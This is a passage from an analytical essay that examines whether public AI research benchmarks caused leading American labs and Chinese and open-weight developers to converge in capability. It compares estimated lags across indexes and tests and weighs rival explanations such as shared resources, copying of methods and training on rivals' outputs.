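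Ding deliberately leaves out benchmark scores, which reveal progress more directly than a warning does. If the same incentives apply to scores, a laboratory with a lead worth protecting would publish less, and the public record would make the race look closer than it is. Anthropic's removal of evidence from METR's assessment fits this pattern. However, the wish to attract customers and investors gives laboratories a reason to publish more. Ding also gives a real example in which news of progress drew a quick response without a benchmark score. OpenAI reported that it began work on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere.

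Companies may withhold more results as a race goes on. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016) models a two-stage race in which a company that discloses an intermediate result also helps its rival. In the model, no company discloses such results after a certain point.

*Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) presents the model closest to the subject of public benchmarks. Developers divide their investment among several skills, and each tries to beat its rivals on shared tests at the lowest cost. Giving a skill more weight in the tests makes improving it more valuable, which is the mechanism behind the redirection premise. But a shared target need not produce similar AI models. In one of the paper's examples, two skills count equally, and each developer is four times as productive in one as in the other. Each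 invests only in the skill it is better at.

Performance gaps can nevertheless close if improvement becomes harder at higher levels. A follower can then catch up without learning anything from the leader, because it has easier improvements left to make and competition gives it a reason to make them. The gaps may persist if the leader invests much more or has a lasting advantage in turning investment into ability.

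Raman and colleagues looked for this pattern on LM Arena, a site where people compare models' answers. Among 12 developers with enough releases, a deficit ten points larger in a category was associated with 4.8 points more improvement at the next release, after allowing for lasting differences between developers and for general progress in each category. This somewhat supports the idea that followers catch up, but the improvement was associated mainly with a developer's own weakness in a category, not with an unusually strong rival there. A developer fixing its weak points would produce the same pattern without looking at anyone else's score, so Raman and colleagues do not claim that the leaderboard caused the catching up.

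## How close the rivals are, and what else could explain it

In the race models, close rivals behave differently from distant ones, so the distance between the laboratories matters. On public tests, the leading American companies are close together, and the best open-weight models are roughly three to eight months behind them. These gaps have not narrowed consistently since the first AI research benchmarks appeared in late 2024, and many things other than the benchmarks could explain why the laboratories are close.

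### Anthropic, OpenAI and Google

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score, on a scale that gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. Epoch AI gave these scores in the summer of 2026:

| Model | Developer | Released | Score | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | April 2026 | 161.3 | 158.4–170.3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | June 2026 | 161.0 | 158.2–169.2 |
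| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | February 2026 | 155.1 | 152.5–163.0 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | Alibaba | May 2026 | 153.2 | 150.8–160.4 |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | June 2026 | 152.7 | 149.0–159.7 |

OpenAI and Anthropic were level, and Google was six points behind, mainly because its best model was older. When Gemini 3.1 Pro came out, the best public model led it by less than one point. All three companies have released stronger models since.

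They are also close in the opinion of users. In March 2026, according to Stanford HAI (2026), Anthropic's rating on LM Arena was 1,503, Google's 1,494 and OpenAI's 1,481. DeepSeek had 1,424. The ratings work like those in chess, so a lead of d points means that people prefer the leader's answer with probability

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

Anthropic's model should win 53% of head-to-head votes against OpenAI's, given its 22-point lead, and 61% against DeepSeek's, given its 79-point lead. Votes like these may understate differences in research ability, because many everyday questions don't need the best model.

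The leaders were already close before anyone published an AI research benchmark. GPT-4 led Epoch AI's index for about a year from March 2023, but its lead ended about half a year before MLE-bench appeared. The second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months.

### How a score becomes a number of months

Analysts convert a gap in scores into time by finding the date when the leader first reached the follower's score. Raschka (2026) did this in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, using an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. The model scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. By 3 December, Kimi was still the best open-weight model, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

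The lag depends on when it is measured, because it grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. It also depends on what counts as a release. Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, before publishing the weights. If the October version was as good as the open-weight one, Moonshot was only one to two months behind Anthropic's public models at launch.

This method measures the backward-looking gap, which scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* distinguishes from the forward-looking one. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 368 on 3 December. The forward-looking gap is the time Moonshot will need to reach that score, and nobody will know it until Moonshot gets there. If Moonshot is speeding up, it will need less time than the backward-looking gap suggests.

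Small errors in a score can change the lag by months, because the best public score rises in steps. GLM-5.2, released on 16 June 2026, shows how much. The table takes its score from the bottom, middle and top of Epoch AI's confidence interval and holds the other models' scores fixed:

| GLM-5.2's score | First public model to reach it | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| 149.0 | GPT-5, August 2025 | 313 days |
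| 152.7 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 210 days |
| 159.7 | GPT-5.5 Pro, April 2026 | 54 days |

The true uncertainty is probably smaller, since some errors raise or lower every model's score together. But a change of a few weeks in a published lag is rarely strong evidence of a trend.

Time horizons allow a smoother conversion, because they grow at a fairly steady rate:

lag = doubling time × log₂(leader's horizon / follower's horizon).

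Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) fitted trends to METR's data and found that closed models' time horizons doubled every 5.5 months and were 1.74 times as long as those of open-weight models. At that rate, open-weight models were 5.5 × log₂ 1.74, or about 4.4, months behind.

### Open-weight and Chinese models

Two government bodies make their own estimates. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compares Chinese models with earlier American ones, as in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tracks hacking ability, as in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Epoch AI publishes both kinds of estimate, including Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

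| Source | Date | Model | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Best open-weight models | General | 4 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | 6 months |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | 8 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| UK AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cybersecurity | 4–7 months |

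Epoch AI calculates that Chinese models as a group, open or closed, have lagged by an average of seven months since 2023, with a minimum of four and a maximum of 14.

The choice of tests explains part of the spread. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, which would put it no more than two months behind. CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, a private test of translating programs from one language into another. Its results on several tests show how uneven the gap is:

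| Test | Published? | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench | No | 41.7% | 60.7% | 78.0% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software faults) | Yes | 75.3% | 87.1% | 81.0% |
| ExploitBench (attacking a browser's code) | Yes | 21.4% | 38.1% | 40.7% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | Yes | 91.4% | 90.9% | 95.5% |
| OTIS AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | Yes | 98.6% | 97.1% | 100.0% |

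CAISI rates models on a scale where a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. If we treat the percentages as chances of success, GPT-5.5's odds are about 5 times GLM-5.2's on PortBench, a private programming test, and 1.4 times on SWE-bench Verified, a public one. On CAISI's scale, those gaps are 278 and 58 points, so the gap is almost five times as large on the private test.

*How far behind are open models?* found the same pattern across 17 benchmarks, with open models 8 to 10 months behind on the private ones and 4 to 6 months behind on the public ones. Developers may train towards well-known tests, or public questions may leak into training data. But the difference between public and private tests can't fully explain the gaps, because GLM-5.2 was also far behind on ExploitBench, which is public. ExploitBench is hard enough for a large gap to show, while the mathematics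 tests are nearly saturated.

In a passage that 4o4-ai quotes, Nathan Lambert of the newsletter Interconnects describes open-weight laboratories as "technically very strong at keeping pace on well-established benchmarks". He considers closed models more robust and useful than open ones with similar scores. If he is right, open-weight laboratories are further behind than their public scores suggest.

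### What unreleased models hide

These estimates compare models that outsiders can use. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If the leader keeps a model for L months before releasing it and the follower keeps its own for F months, then

true gap = public gap + L − F.

Suppose two laboratories publish similar results two months apart. If the leader waited four months to publish and the follower waited one, the real gap is five months. If the leader waited one month and the follower three, there is no gap.

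Anthropic has at least once had a substantial lead that its public models did not show. In April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview, which partner organisations were using before its public release, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). CAISI measured the model at 57.2% on ExploitBench and 80.1% on PortBench. Opus 4.8, which Anthropic released at the end of May, reached 38.1% and 60.7%. A rival that matched Opus 4.8 on its release day would still have been well behind Mythos Preview.

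METR found that Anthropic's internal progress has roughly doubled, which makes L more important because each month of delay now hides more progress. Outsiders rarely know L or F for any laboratory, so the size of the public gap is a poor guide to which one would reach automated AI research first, or by how much.

### Whether the gaps narrowed

Different measures moved in different directions after the first AI research benchmarks appeared:

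| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's general index | 3 months (October 2025) | 4 months (May 2026) |
| UK AISI's cybersecurity tests | 6–10 months (most of 2025) | 4–7 months (July 2026) |
| Raschka's lag when weights came out | 71 days (Llama 3.1, July 2024) and 130 days (DeepSeek-R1, January 2025) | 95 days (Kimi K3) and 64 days (Kimi K3.1 Pro) in 2026 |

In the cybersecurity row, the gap seems to have stopped narrowing. UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 2026) reports that the gap "has broadly held". Kimi matched Anthropic's June model on three new simulated networks, though neither completed the hardest one.

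Only Llama 3.1 in this table predates MLE-bench, and its lag was about the same as the latest Kimi's. *How far behind are open models?* dates the smallest gap to around January 2025, three months after MLE-bench came out, which is very little time for a laboratory to change its research and train a new model. Dborin found in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* that the lag had shrunk on a popular combined index but stayed just under five months when averaged over 18 benchmarks. Much of the improvement came from coding.

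Few of these figures concern AI R&D directly. The best comparison uses METR's time horizon, on which Mozilla puts the lag at 4.4 months, almost the same as Epoch AI's four months for general ability. This gives no sign that followers are closer on a test relevant to AI research than they are in general ability. Results on other tests conflict. The gap on PostTrainBench shrank, but the scaffolds also changed, and the best Chinese model on RE-Bench was very far behind Anthropic's.

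Mozilla's trends give one hint that open models are catching up. Open models' horizons doubled every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 for closed models. If both trends continued, open models would match closed models in about eleven months. But few open models have a measured horizon, and if closed models' horizons doubled every 3.6 months, as the faster estimate has it, open models would not be catching up.

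The available data therefore cannot show whether AI research benchmarks narrowed the gap. A better study would run old and new models from the same leader and follower, in the same scaffold, on two sets of tasks: one resembling the published AI research benchmarks, and another that is equally hard and equally easy to score but covers skills no well-known benchmark tests. If the gap shrank after publication only on the first set, the benchmarks would be a plausible cause. The companies would also have to disclose when each model first reached its scores internally.

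### Other reasons for small gaps

The simplest explanation for why the leading American laboratories are so close is that they have similar resources. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) argues that computing power is the biggest factor in who can compete at the frontier. But computing power can't explain why Chinese companies are only months behind, because they have much less of it. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Z.ai combined.

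Epoch AI's estimates for single models show how loosely training computing and scores are related:

| Model | Released | Training computing (10²⁴ calculations) | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 500 | 147.1 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 66 | 150.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 | 148.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 9.7 | 149.7 |

The first two estimates are speculative. Even so, Moonshot came within two points of GPT-5 less than six months later, with perhaps a tenth of the computing power. Something other than computing power must be making up most of the difference, and *Keeping up with the GPTs* considers whether each candidate factor helps followers more than leaders.

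Researchers who change employers take knowledge with them, which probably makes the American laboratories more alike. This movement is less likely to help the Chinese laboratories. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for prices, and most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. People also move from smaller laboratories to the leaders, so the leaders gain knowledge too.

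Laboratories can copy methods without hiring anyone. OpenAI's o1 was the first reasoning model, meaning one that works through a problem at length before answering. Within months of its release, several rivals produced their own, some with several times less computing. A small academic team came close to reproducing Google DeepMind's protein-folding system AlphaFold 2 within seven months, despite limited public information. The Muon optimizer spread between laboratories in a similar way. SemiAnalysis describes a cycle in which one company jumps ahead and the others work out how it did so.

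Copying has limits as a way for followers to catch up, and leaders can copy followers too. A follower that understood a new method on the day of its release might still need three months to train a model with it. MiniMax and Z.ai also spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, so they evidently still have a lot to find out for themselves.

Training on a rival's outputs is more one-sided. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. Epoch AI thinks the practice could let a follower approach frontier ability with several times less computing, though probably not ten times less. About 4 billion tokens can transfer much of a model's reasoning ability, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude.

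The gains from training on another model's outputs are uneven, however. A version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, scored 83.9% on a mathematics test, compared with R1's 97.3%, but only 33.8% on graduate-level science, compared with R1's 71.5%. This could help explain why Chinese models nearly match the leaders on some tests and trail badly on others. Training on outputs could also explain why the lag persists, since a follower can't start until it has access to the leading model.

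Laboratories may also buy training environments from the same suppliers. If one firm sold similar programming tasks to several of them, their models would improve at the same skills even without a published benchmark. This explanation has the least public evidence, because the contracts are usually private. Purchase records would help test it, especially if they showed whether laboratories ordered tasks resembling a benchmark soon after it appeared.

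Of these explanations, similar resources best fits how close the American leaders are to one another, and training on rivals' outputs best fits how close the Chinese followers are to the leaders. Benchmarks could still contribute, for instance by showing a follower which of the leader's skills to copy first, though a follower could also learn that by using the leader's products.

Some of these forces may weaken. A leader can withhold its best model, which stops rivals from training on it, and use that model to speed up its own research. Lambert suggests in Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* that closed laboratories could also pull ahead by training directly on user feedback. Tang Jie, the head of Z.ai, has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening.

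### Why programming and mathematics sped up

If benchmarks attract effort, progress should be fastest in the fields with the most prominent tests. Epoch AI's April 2026 study fits this prediction, since it found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics. It tracked four measures: the general index, METR's time horizon, a combination of mathematics tests, and WeirdML, in which a model writes code to classify data. For each, the researchers fitted eight kinds of growth curve to early results and checked which best predicted the next six months.

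Progress sped up on every measure except WeirdML. Two straight lines fit the data best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, and the reasoning models improved two to three times as fast.

Benchmarks may have drawn the laboratories' effort to programming and mathematics. Epoch AI notes that laboratories have explicitly targeted both. Customers pay for programming, so sales could explain the effort there. Few customers need competition mathematics, yet its tests have been among the most popular in launch announcements, which suggests that prestige matters.

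The other explanation is that these fields are easier to train for, because a computer can check the answers. A laboratory might choose mathematics for this reason alone, hoping that the reasoning skills will carry over to other work. The timing of the speed-up is consistent with this, since it coincided with reasoning models and heavier use of reinforcement learning.

Progress on WeirdML did not speed up even though a computer can score it too, so automatic scoring is not enough by itself to cause a speed-up. Epoch AI suggests that the test's conditions, with five attempts and no outside tools, differ from those that laboratories train for. This supports the view that the choice of training tasks matters, but it doesn't show that benchmarks determined that choice. The evidence is also limited, because only about a year of WeirdML results predates reasoning models.

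The two readings are hard to separate because the same property makes a task easy to train on and easy to turn into a benchmark. But AI research benchmarks can't have started the acceleration in Epoch AI's general index, which Epoch AI dates to April 2024, six months before MLE-bench, though older mathematics and programming tests could have. Even then, the study would support only the acceleration claim, not the convergence claim, because it tracks the best models and not how quickly followers caught up with them.
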